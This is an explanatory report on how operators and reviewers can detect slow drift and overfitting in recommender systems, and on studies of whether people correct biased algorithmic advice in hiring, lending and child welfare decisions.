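| Automatic method | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|
| Selecting items for review | How serious each kind of fault is, and how many checks to leave to chance |
| Automated risk review | Which rules to apply, and which cases go to a person |
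| Language models as raters | What counts as a good recommendation, and how closely the model must match people |
| Inverse weighting | How to estimate the chance of being seen, and where to cap the weights |
| Random exploration | How much traffic to use, and which users get the random items |
| Exposure limits | Whom to protect, and how many clicks to give up for it |

Meta's experts still write the rules for posts and design, train and evaluate the AI that applies them, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). People have also usually handled users' appeals, which can reveal mistakes that the automatic system made with confidence.

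Some of these choices depend on why an item is popular. Stoecker and colleagues point out that a feedback loop can usefully bring a high-quality item to more people, but that it is hard to tell earned popularity from popularity the system created. Suppose a song gets a tenth of all plays on a music service. Limiting it to 5% of plays would correct the error if the song owed half its plays to a lucky early placement, but would hold back a deserved success if listeners liked it. Someone has to decide which explanation is more likely before setting the limit, and may need to run an experiment.

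## What would a reviewer have to see to detect compounding bias or overfitting?

An experiment can distinguish an item's own appeal from popularity the system created, but only if someone compares totals across many users and rounds of retraining. Four tools provide those totals.

| Instrument | What it reveals | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | How people respond to items the system did not pick for them | Some users get worse recommendations |
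| Frozen baseline | The total change since a fixed earlier version | It mixes the system's drift with changes in taste |
| Holdout | How much of the change the system caused | Some users stay on an ageing system, which engineers must keep running |
| Control chart | Whether a quantity has moved more than chance would explain | Staff spend time on false alarms |

### Why item review misses a drift in totals

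Suppose crime stories make up 10% of what a news app shows its readers, and each retraining raises that share by 1% of its current value. After 50 retrainings, the share reaches 10% × 1.01⁵⁰, or about 16.4%. If every story is accurate, recent and interesting to the reader who gets it, a reviewer who saw them one at a time would be right to approve them all.

Looking at a whole feed helps only a little. If a feed has 20 stories and each has the same independent chance of being about crime, 13% of feeds contain four or more crime stories at the start, and 42% do after 50 retrainings. A reviewer who opens one feed and finds four crime stories can't tell whether the original model or the retrained one produced it.

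Counting the stories isn't quite enough either, because of position bias. De Pasquale and colleagues define a user's exposure to a group of items as

Exposure = Σ π(*k*) × *g*(*k*),

where π(*k*) is the visibility of position *k*, and *g*(*k*) is 1 if the item there belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three positions have visibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A single crime story gets 14% of the total exposure in the last position and 57% in the first, although it is one story in three either way. The same paper distinguishes fairness at each step from fairness over time, because the feedback loop can undo a one-off correction.

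People's judgements of single items can still help if the items are sampled so that the judgements can be combined into an overall measure. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) sampled items that got more views under a new version of a recommender than under the old one, and items that got fewer. Five raters judged how out of date each item was, and an item counted as stale if at least three raters called it stale. If the items that gained views are stale less often than the items that lost them, the new version reduces staleness. The raters don't have to notice this trend themselves, because it is measured by comparing the two samples.

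### Fifty small changes or one large one

A reviewer who wants to know whether crime's share differs between two versions needs enough impressions from each. If the true shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number required from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a single retraining, with shares of 0.10 and 0.101, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1808/0.001², or about 1.4 million. For all 50 retrainings, with shares of 0.10 and 0.1645, it gives about 430. The second result is much smaller because the required sample size falls with the square of the difference, and the total change is 64 times as large as the first step.

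| Retrainings | Crime's share | Observations needed to detect the change since the latest version | Observations needed to detect the change since the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 1,420,000 | 1,420,000 |
| 10 | 11.0% | 1,280,000 | 13,500 |
| 25 | 12.8% | 1,080,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 16.4% | 810,000 | 430 |

With 10,000 impressions from each version, a test comparing the system before and after the first retraining would have a 5.6% chance of a significant result, barely more than the 5% chance if nothing had changed. With the same number of impressions, the total change after 50 retrainings would be unmistakable.

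The formula treats impressions as independent, but stories in one reader's feed tend to resemble one another. If each reader contributes 20 impressions with a correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The reviewer would then need about 4.1 million impressions to detect the effect of one retraining and about 1,250 to detect the combined effect of all 50.

A large service can easily collect four million impressions, so it is more likely to miss slow drift because of the rule it applies to the result. Suppose a guardrail blocks any new version that moves crime's share by more than 2% of its value, and each retraining raises the share by 1%. If the operator always compares with the latest version, as A-MLE's main gate does, all 50 retrainings pass and the share ends up 64% higher, even if every measurement is accurate. If the operator compared with a frozen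 baseline instead, the second retraining would exceed the 2% limit.

### Did the system drift, or did readers change?

The objection to a frozen baseline is that readers may really want more crime news than they did a year ago, perhaps because of a famous trial, and publishers may be writing more of it. A reviewer who only compares January's figures with December's would attribute any resulting increase in crime news to the recommender.

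A concurrent random holdout separates these causes. In January, the operator picks 1% of readers at random and keeps them on the current version while everyone else gets the updates. That version still responds to new stories and to readers' recent clicks, so its output can change. Suppose by December crime makes up 14% of what the holdout group sees and 16.4% of what everyone else sees. Both groups lived through the same trial and had the same stories available, so those shared causes explain the rise from 10% to 14%. The updates explain the other 2.4 points. By the formula above, detecting that gap takes about 3,400 observations from each group.

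*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test of this kind that Netflix ran from February to April 2025. For 60 days, some of the 8.56 million participating subscribers kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the others got each improvement as engineers released it. The researchers could not use viewing shares from before the test as their baseline, because titles kept entering and leaving the catalogue.

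The updates made recommendations less concentrated. In the updated group, the sum of squared shares, which Claussen and colleagues used to measure concentration in reading, was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays, while viewing time was 0.37% higher. Exposure moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half. Netflix had tested each update separately, but this comparison measured their combined effect. The result shows that successive updates do not always favour popular items, but the comparison could not reveal a bias that both versions already had in February.

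Most experiments are too short to catch slow drift. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests at these companies typically last three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most last two weeks or less. If the news app retrained weekly, crime's share would reach only 10.2% in two weeks, and detecting that rise would take about 350,000 observations per group.

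The experts did not think short tests were generally misleading. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But this evidence covers only single changes, and the workshop paper leaves out methods for measuring the combined effect of many changes. It still concludes that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

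A long holdout becomes less useful as the old system ages. In *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a model without updates got worse at predicting users' next items, keeping 97% of its initial score on one standard measure of ranking quality after a week and 92% after a month. People in the holdout therefore get worse recommendations over time, and more of the gap between them and other users reflects the old model's age. An operator could start a new holdout every few months and keep only a small group on the oldest version.

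### How a holdout becomes contaminated

Retraining the holdout's model would keep it current, but if the model trains on everyone's clicks, the two groups are no longer separate. In the news app, most readers see more crime stories and so click more of them. If the holdout's model learns from those clicks, crime's share in the holdout might rise from 14% to 15.2%. The measured gap would halve to 1.2 points, and the number of observations needed to detect it would roughly quadruple, to 13,500.

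*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this "symbiosis bias" and reports signs of it in a test on a large recommender. The system boosted recently published content in a quarter of countries. People in the other countries also engaged more with recent content if their viewing overlapped heavily with that of the boosted countries, probably because both versions of the system trained on a common log. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence, a correlation between countries, is not fully rigorous.

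Shared data can even make the worse system look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for a simplified recommender that always shows whichever item has done best so far. On its own, such a system can settle on a poor item and never discover a better one. In an A/B test with a shared log, it learns from the other system's experiments without having to recommend items that may be worse. Li and colleagues suggest increasing the apparent winner's share of traffic in steps. If overall performance falls as that share grows, the apparent winner is probably the worse system.

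The holdout and the main system still draw on the same stories, even when their data is kept separate. Publishers may write more crime stories because the main system rewards them, and the holdout's readers will then see more crime too. In the example, the recommender would then have caused some of the rise from 10% to 14% that looked like a change in the news or in readers' taste.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a possible case of creators adapting in this way at the games platform Roblox. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but improved results afterwards, perhaps because creators had redesigned their images to suit it. Zheng and Zhao recommend checking which items gain exposure as a change reaches more users, and whether exposure becomes more concentrated on popular items.

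Engineers can reduce contamination in several ways, each with a drawback:

- **Separate training data.** Each version learns only from its own group. A 1% holdout then has 1% of the data, so its model gets worse for that reason alone.
- **Assignment by country or cluster.** People with similar tastes get the same version, so less information passes between groups. The estimates are less precise, and some overlap remains.
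- **Separate users and items.** *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) gives the example of pairing 5% of users with 5% of the catalogue. This can reveal effects on the catalogue that an ordinary split of users can't, but each group has fewer items to choose from.

### What random traffic adds

A holdout shows whether updates changed what people see, while random traffic shows how people respond to items the system didn't choose for them. Suppose readers click on 3% of randomly placed crime stories in January. If the rate is still 3% in December, a change in taste probably doesn't explain the rise in crime's share. If it has reached 4%, readers' interest has grown. Detecting that increase takes about 5,300 random impressions of crime stories in each period, or 53,000 random impressions across all topics if a tenth of stories are about crime. To learn whether the recommender created the new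 interest, the operator would also have to compare how often holdout readers and everyone else click on randomly placed crime stories.

Kuaishou has released data showing how much logs of recommended videos can differ from logs of randomly chosen ones. On some requests, it replaced one recommended video with a random one from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12,472 people watched the same 5,486 videos when they were recommended and when they were chosen at random. On average, people watched 34% of a video's length when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was chosen at random.

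A good recommender should match people with videos they want to watch, so most of that gap is not evidence of bias. Differences between categories are more worrying. Seven of the ten categories with the highest average viewing in the ordinary log were also in the top ten for random insertions. A manager who used the ordinary log to choose ten categories to promote would therefore have picked three that the random data did not support. The data do not include each video's position in the list, so position could explain part of the difference.

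Showing random items harms the users who see them. Microsoft's Bing search engine limited its shuffling of advertisements and page layouts to less than 1% of traffic because the harm to users was "very high", according to *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (2020). A milder method in *ACT* (2025) puts two random candidates in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests, rather than shuffling the whole list. Engineers can then check which of the two a new ranking formula would have ranked higher.

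### When should an alarm go off?

Nobody can study every total after every retraining, so operators use control charts, which track a quantity over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is well suited to slow drift because it adds up small departures from a target:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *K*).

Here *x*ₜ is the latest measurement, μ is the target and *K* is an allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit, *H*. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the usual way to set *H* is to choose how long the chart should run, on average, before a false alarm.

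Suppose the news app measures crime's share from 10,000 impressions after each retraining, which gives random variation of about 0.3 percentage points. It sets *K* at half that variation (0.15 points) and *H* at five times it (1.5 points). With the target fixed at 10%, the drift would typically set off the alarm at the seventh retraining, when the share is 10.7%. If the operator instead resets the target to the previous version's share each time, the first increases are all smaller than *K*, and the drift would not bring the chart near its limit in 50 retrainings.

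Averages over recent weeks can hide drift in the same way. The American retailer Target uses a language model to score samples of its recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks on the average score. One compares the latest scores with the past seven days and triggers a warning if the average has fallen by 1.5 points. The other looks for gradual decline by comparing the past seven days with the past 30, and triggers a warning at a gap of 1 point. If the average fell steadily by half a point a month, it would drop from 7 to 4 in six months, but the gap between the seven-day and 30-day averages would stay at about 0.2 points, and neither check would trigger a warning. Comparing recent scores with a fixed reference from the first month would reveal the decline.

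More sensitive alarms also go off more often when nothing is wrong. With the settings in the news example, one chart would give a false alarm about once every 930 retrainings, but 100 charts, one for each group, would together give one about every nine. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five common methods of detecting changes in data and found that a standard correction for running many checks reduced false alarms but often made the methods miss more real changes. Target's developers chose a version of the scoring instructions that produced fewer alerts, partly so that staff could keep up. In tests against human labels, that version found 58% of the poor recommendations, down from 75%.

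A limit that works for one population may also fail for another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts on medical risk models by introducing a drift into 48 data streams from three patient cohorts. At a middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed drifts came from another. The paper therefore recommends no default limit. An operator should decide in advance how many false alarms it can accept, then set the limit using data from its own users. This advice also applies to recommenders, because they too serve groups whose behaviour varies by different amounts.

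Operators' other safety checks mainly guard against sudden failures. Lees and Martin Montull (2025), in *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems*, describe how Meta protects its advertising system while thousands of experiments run at once. Software tests a new model offline, then releases it region by region with health checks, and engineers have a "big red button" for emergencies. These measures can stop a broken model quickly, but a model that raises one group's exposure by a relative 1% could pass every check.

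### How to tell overfitting from improvement

Overfitting also shows up only in comparisons, and each kind leaves a different pattern.

| What the reviewer sees | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The score rises on a reused test set, but not on new data from the same log | Overfitting to the test set |
| The score rises on new logged data, but not on random traffic | Overfitting to the system's own log |
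| The score falls on logged data, but rises on random traffic | A real improvement that the old log penalises |
| Watch time rises in repeated live tests, but satisfaction or long-term use does not | Overfitting to a proxy metric |
| Scores rise on new data and random traffic, and live tests improve both watch time and satisfaction | A real improvement |

An operator that tests changes only on its log will reject some of the best ones, such as switching to the ranker described earlier that puts local stories first.

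A flat score on random traffic is informative only if the sample was big enough to show an increase. Suppose a reviewer tests two rankers on pairs of random items, counting how often each ranks the clicked item higher. Telling 61% from 60% takes about 37,500 usable pairs per ranker. If users click on exactly one item in 4% of pairs, the operator has to show about 940,000 pairs to get that many usable ones.

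Engineers can also check whether a score on logged data predicts live results. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) did this on the German shopping site OTTO and found that some offline measures predicted purchases. A combination of two of them was a strong indicator of how many units the site would sell. If a score hasn't been shown to predict live results, a rise in it is weak grounds for a launch.

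Reviewers may need to wait months or years to recognise overfitting to a proxy metric. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook removed some quality measures, most importantly those against clickbait and pages crowded with advertisements, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, it was less active than other users. A reviewer who saw only the first month would have concluded that the quality measures were bad for the service. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months.

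A holdout can also show how much of a team's claimed progress was luck. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) explains that adding up the measured gains of past winners overstates their real effect, because some of them won through noise. For example, the gains in total viewing time from NetEase's nine reported launches add up to 10.83%, a sum that Zhang and colleagues present only as a description. Comparing other users with a holdout group that received none of the nine changes would show the changes' combined effect. If that effect were smaller than 10.83%, some of the gains might have been luck, though they could also have faded or overlapped. Without a holdout, an operator can reduce the overstatement by using one part of each experiment's data to pick the winner and another part to estimate its gain.

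### Who decides what to track?

Somebody has to choose a manageable number of groups to monitor in advance, based on which harms are plausible and serious. Software could in principle monitor every group for every outcome, but there are too many. Twenty yes-or-no traits, such as whether an item is new, local or from a small publisher, define more than a million combinations. If each were tested at the 5% level, about 52,000 would show a significant change even if nothing had happened. A stricter threshold would remove most of those false alarms but would also hide many small drifts.

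The choice of groups determines which faults a reviewer can see. At Target, the monitoring system traced a cluster of alerts to a calculation error that affected slow-selling products in a few categories. Suppose such products account for 0.5% of traffic and the error cuts clicks on them by 40%. Total clicks fall by only 0.2%, which is easy to overlook. The labels that define the groups can also be wrong. In the Kuaishou data, a model predicted each video's category, and Zhang and colleagues did not treat those predictions as manually checked. If a model starts labeling true-crime videos as entertainment, crime's measured share will fall even though the feed has not changed.

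The outcome a reviewer measures matters as much as the group they measure it for. At Netflix, a reviewer who tracked only overall concentration would have seen a clear improvement, while one responsible for the least popular half of the catalogue would have seen almost none. None of the four instruments can determine how much crime news a reader ought to get. January's version may already have shown too much, in which case returning to 10% would restore an old error. An editor has to set an acceptable range before anyone can say whether 16.4% is a fault.

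## Do people correct biased recommendations when they are asked to check them?

A reviewer can see all the right comparisons and still approve a biased change, because people often go along with software that is usually right. Most of the evidence concerns advice about single cases rather than feeds, such as which applicant to hire or which family to investigate. It applies fairly directly to item review but less so to launch review, where a person judges totals for millions of users.

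### Automation bias, lapsing attention and rare faults

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice too readily, leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a moderator removes a harmless post because a filter flagged it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software gave no warning. Omission errors are the greater danger when bias compounds, because a recommender doesn't warn anyone about the items it has stopped showing.

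*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which students doing a simulated flight task cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and sometimes followed its advice when it was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software made doctors 26% more likely to make a wrong judgement. An increase of that size would turn 20 wrong judgements in 100 into about 25.

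People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to ignore useful advice, often after seeing the software make an error. To avoid both mistakes, a reviewer has to tell good advice from bad, not just trust the software less.

People's attention lapses when a system seldom needs their help. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, which was long enough for its operator to become complacent. The article says the car alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

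Rare faults make careful checking hard to sustain and hard to measure. In the earlier example, one item in 2,000 is faulty and each check takes 30 seconds, so a reviewer checks 960 items in an eight-hour day and sees a faulty one about every second day. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.95% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of faulty items but wrongly flags 1% of good ones might even look worse. Every 2,000 items would produce about 20 false alarms and 0.8 correct flags, so only one flag in 26 would be right.

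### Professionals with fair or discriminatory advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, then decide how much of a profitable loan to return to the lender.

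The researchers trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third got no advice, a third got advice from the fair system, and a third got advice from the generic one. The researchers told participants which system they had, warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed how each trait affected an applicant's grade. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

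The professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more if they had always followed either system.

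Even this weak influence changed who the professionals chose. Without advice, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair system they favoured neither sex, and with the generic one they favoured men. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. Suppose professionals choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman. If advice that always favours the man changes 50 of those choices, or one in 20 of all decisions, the women's total falls to 470.

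The experiment used small payments and artificial tasks, so it may not predict how the same people would act at work. The pay scheme also gave participants no financial reason to prefer the fair system, which predicted performance less accurately (about 85% against 91%). But the follow-up interviews suggest that a workplace could add its own pressures. The 13 people interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

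### Résumé screeners who copied the bias

People relied much more on the advice in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an American experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) that analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed online by 528 people. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified. Two of them were White, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

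The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
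| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

The advice influenced even participants who called it poor. When it was severely biased towards non-White candidates, they were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs than they were without advice.

The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the advice did not leave the imaginary employer with a worse hire. The experiment therefore does not show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate. The bias was also hard to spot. A severely biased system recommended both White candidates for a high-status job, but a system that picked two of the four at random would do the same one time in six. Each participant saw only one severely biased list, and people who review a single feed face the same difficulty. Five such lists in a row would occur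 by chance once in 7,776 times, so somebody who reviewed the lists together could have recognised the pattern.

### Spotting a bias without being able to correct it

Johannes Walter and two co-authors examined in a series of papers whether people learn to deal with poor advice. In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) reported that participants in an online experiment could not verify an algorithm's quality. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary.

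According to the revised version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), participants had 60 seconds to estimate how many dots were in an image containing between 942 and 3,084. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again, and repeated this for 16 images. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges and extrapolated to the rest of the image. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were too low.

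One group of participants saw the patches and an explanation of the method, a second learned the right answer after each round, and a third got both aids. The table compares each group with participants who got neither.

| Aid | Reliance on the advice | Accuracy of the final guess |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Lower | No better, and possibly worse |
| Right answer after each round | Lower | Better |
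| Both | Lowest | About the same |

The explanation made people more sceptical but did not give them a better estimate. Suppose an image has 2,000 dots, the algorithm estimates 1,400 and a participant first guesses 900. If the participant realises that the algorithm is biased and goes back to 900, they will be off by 1,100 instead of 600. The algorithm was more accurate than the guesses of people without either aid in 14 of the 16 rounds. People who learned the right answers did better than the algorithm in 14 rounds, perhaps because they could use the last answer as a starting point for the next guess.

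The 2025 results support a weaker claim than Walter's summary of the work in The Parliament Magazine, which said that people do not learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. The explanation reduced reliance but did not improve the guesses. In a further test, 302 people received both aids while the algorithm alternated between good and poor estimates. They followed it more closely when it was accurate, so they could tell good estimates from poor ones to some extent.

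A launch reviewer can rarely learn the right answer so quickly. In the Facebook test described earlier, removing measures against clickbait increased activity at first but reduced it after two years. A reviewer who got feedback after a month would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Child welfare staff who did correct the software

The best evidence that people can correct bad advice comes from child welfare agencies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. Staff need a supervisor's approval to skip investigating families with the highest predicted risk of having a child removed from home.

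A technical fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from incorrect data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. They investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake, even though declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval.

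Staff were better at recognising when a score was too low. Among cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators also found more need for help when they visited the families whose scores were too low. They opened a case for services after more than half of these visits, but after only 15% of the other visits in that range.

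The study has two limits. First, many of the errors were small, and even a correctly calculated score only estimates risk. Second, staff corrected individual decisions but do not seem to have discovered the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. An item reviewer could likewise keep making good decisions about single posts without realising that the ranking system had a fault.

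Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what staff using the same tool did with what would have happened if the county had always followed the score. The gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone, but was 9 points with staff deciding. The main result held after the county supplied corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found gaps of 17.9 points under the tool alone and 7.1 points with staff deciding. However, the tool alone had looked 4.5 points more accurate than staff who used it, and with the new data it looked 2 points less accurate.

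The gap between Black and White children can shrink even if staff don't recognise the tool's mistakes. Suppose staff had reversed its recommendation in a random 30% of cases. Following the tool every time would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50% of White children. With the random reversals, the figure for Black children would be 0.7 × 67.9% + 0.3 × 32.1% = 57.2%, and the figure for White children would still be 50%. The gap would be 7.2 points, almost exactly what Stapleton and colleagues observed.

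Cheng and colleagues' interviews and observations are better evidence of judgement. In one case, the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, largely because of the family's past contact with public services. The caseworker recommended against an investigation because the child was already in custody. In another case, a family scored 11, and the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, truancy and dental problems.

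Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", because the county did not design the tool to make decisions without people. They compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Reports about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have a stake in the result, but it is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, because the tool and the staff may each reduce some of the other's bias.

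A randomised trial with 4,681 children in another American county provides stronger evidence that the combination works. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers access to a similar risk score for some families but not others. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigations stayed the same.

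The teams' notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on information it did not contain, such as a recent change in the family. They did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they could not test this directly because the agency could not leave decisions to the software. The trial shows that people and software can complement each other, but it did not test whether people would notice a faulty score.

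### What might explain the difference?

The people who corrected the software had other evidence to compare its recommendations with. Child welfare staff could read the caller's allegations and look up the family's records, while the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw only the traits that the system had already graded.

| Study | Information | Expertise and time | Authority and incentives |
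|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | The same traits the system used | Professionals doing an unfamiliar task | Free to choose, with pay based on results |
| Wilson and colleagues | Full résumés, but similar candidates | Mostly limited hiring experience, four minutes per scenario | Free to choose, with fixed pay |
| Biermann and colleagues | The image | No special expertise, one minute per image | Free to choose, with pay based on accuracy |
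| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The allegation and county records | Trained staff used to working without scores | Some refusals needed approval, and real children were at risk |
| Grimon and Mills | The allegation, family history and colleagues' views | Teams of about five, minutes per decision | Free to choose, with real children at risk |

We cannot tell from the table which of these conditions matters most, because the studies differ in several at once. The authority to reject the advice was clearly not enough on its own, since all the experimental participants had it. The social workers had limited time, since Grimon and Mills describe decisions made in minutes, and *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that research on time pressure is inconclusive.

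People may check recommendations better when they have expertise and a real stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, as did three others that found much weaker bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

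A launch reviewer who sees only gains on logged data is in much the same position as the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study, because the reviewer and the system depend on the same evidence. With results from random traffic or a holdout, the reviewer's position would be closer to that of the child welfare staff.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can help a flawed system stay in use. The 41 policies he surveys restrict decisions made solely by software, emphasise a person's discretion to override it, or require "meaningful" human involvement.

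Green argues that an agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve the results without much thought. Green also argues that letting people override recommendations can introduce new errors, as when American judges increased detention by overriding recommendations to release defendants. A third approach requires meaningful human involvement, which usually means that people have authority to override the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green objects that people often use this authority badly, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and that they give more weight to whatever the software emphasises without realising it.

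Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning with each score and relied on judges to use their discretion. Green thinks those measures eased the court's concerns without improving the score. He argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

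Human oversight can also let managers advertise a system's accuracy when it works but blame its errors on the person who approved them. That person may have had no say in the system's design, its goals or the time allowed for each check.

In *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), Walter replies that the child welfare evidence shows oversight can prevent harm. He proposes testing oversight separately for each high-risk use, giving reviewers feedback where possible, and not relying on it if it fails. Green explicitly rejects simply dropping human oversight, although Walter presents him as wanting to abandon it. Like Walter, Green would require evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it. He also wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and obtain public approval before they start.

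Grimon and Mills's trial is stronger evidence against the claim that discretion seldom helps, because children's health improved when professionals could use the score as they saw fit. But it supports only that arrangement in one agency, not every rule that adds a human approver. Green's criticism concerns people who judge individual decisions as the software makes them, so it applies to a reviewer who approves thousands of flagged posts, but less clearly to a team that decides whether a recommender should operate at all. Launch reviews carry a similar risk of false reassurance, however, if a company cites them as a safeguard without knowing how many faults they catch.

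### Which aids help reviewers?

Researchers have tested several ways to improve checking, with mixed results.

| Aid | Main result |
|---|---|
| Explanation of the algorithm | Biermann and colleagues found less reliance but no gain in accuracy |
| Feedback on the right answer | It improved accuracy by about as much as the explanation appeared to reduce it |
| Warning about discrimination | Gaudeul and colleagues' participants still followed both systems equally often |
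| Test of unconscious associations | Wilson and colleagues found a shift of about 13%, but no single comparison was statistically significant |
| General training and instructions to verify | Automation bias persisted in studies that Green cites |
| Judging before seeing the advice | It reduced excessive reliance in studies summarised in *Trusting the Tool* |

The unconscious association test times how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. When participants took it before choosing candidates, they were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. This result is too uncertain to justify relying on similar training to correct a biased system.

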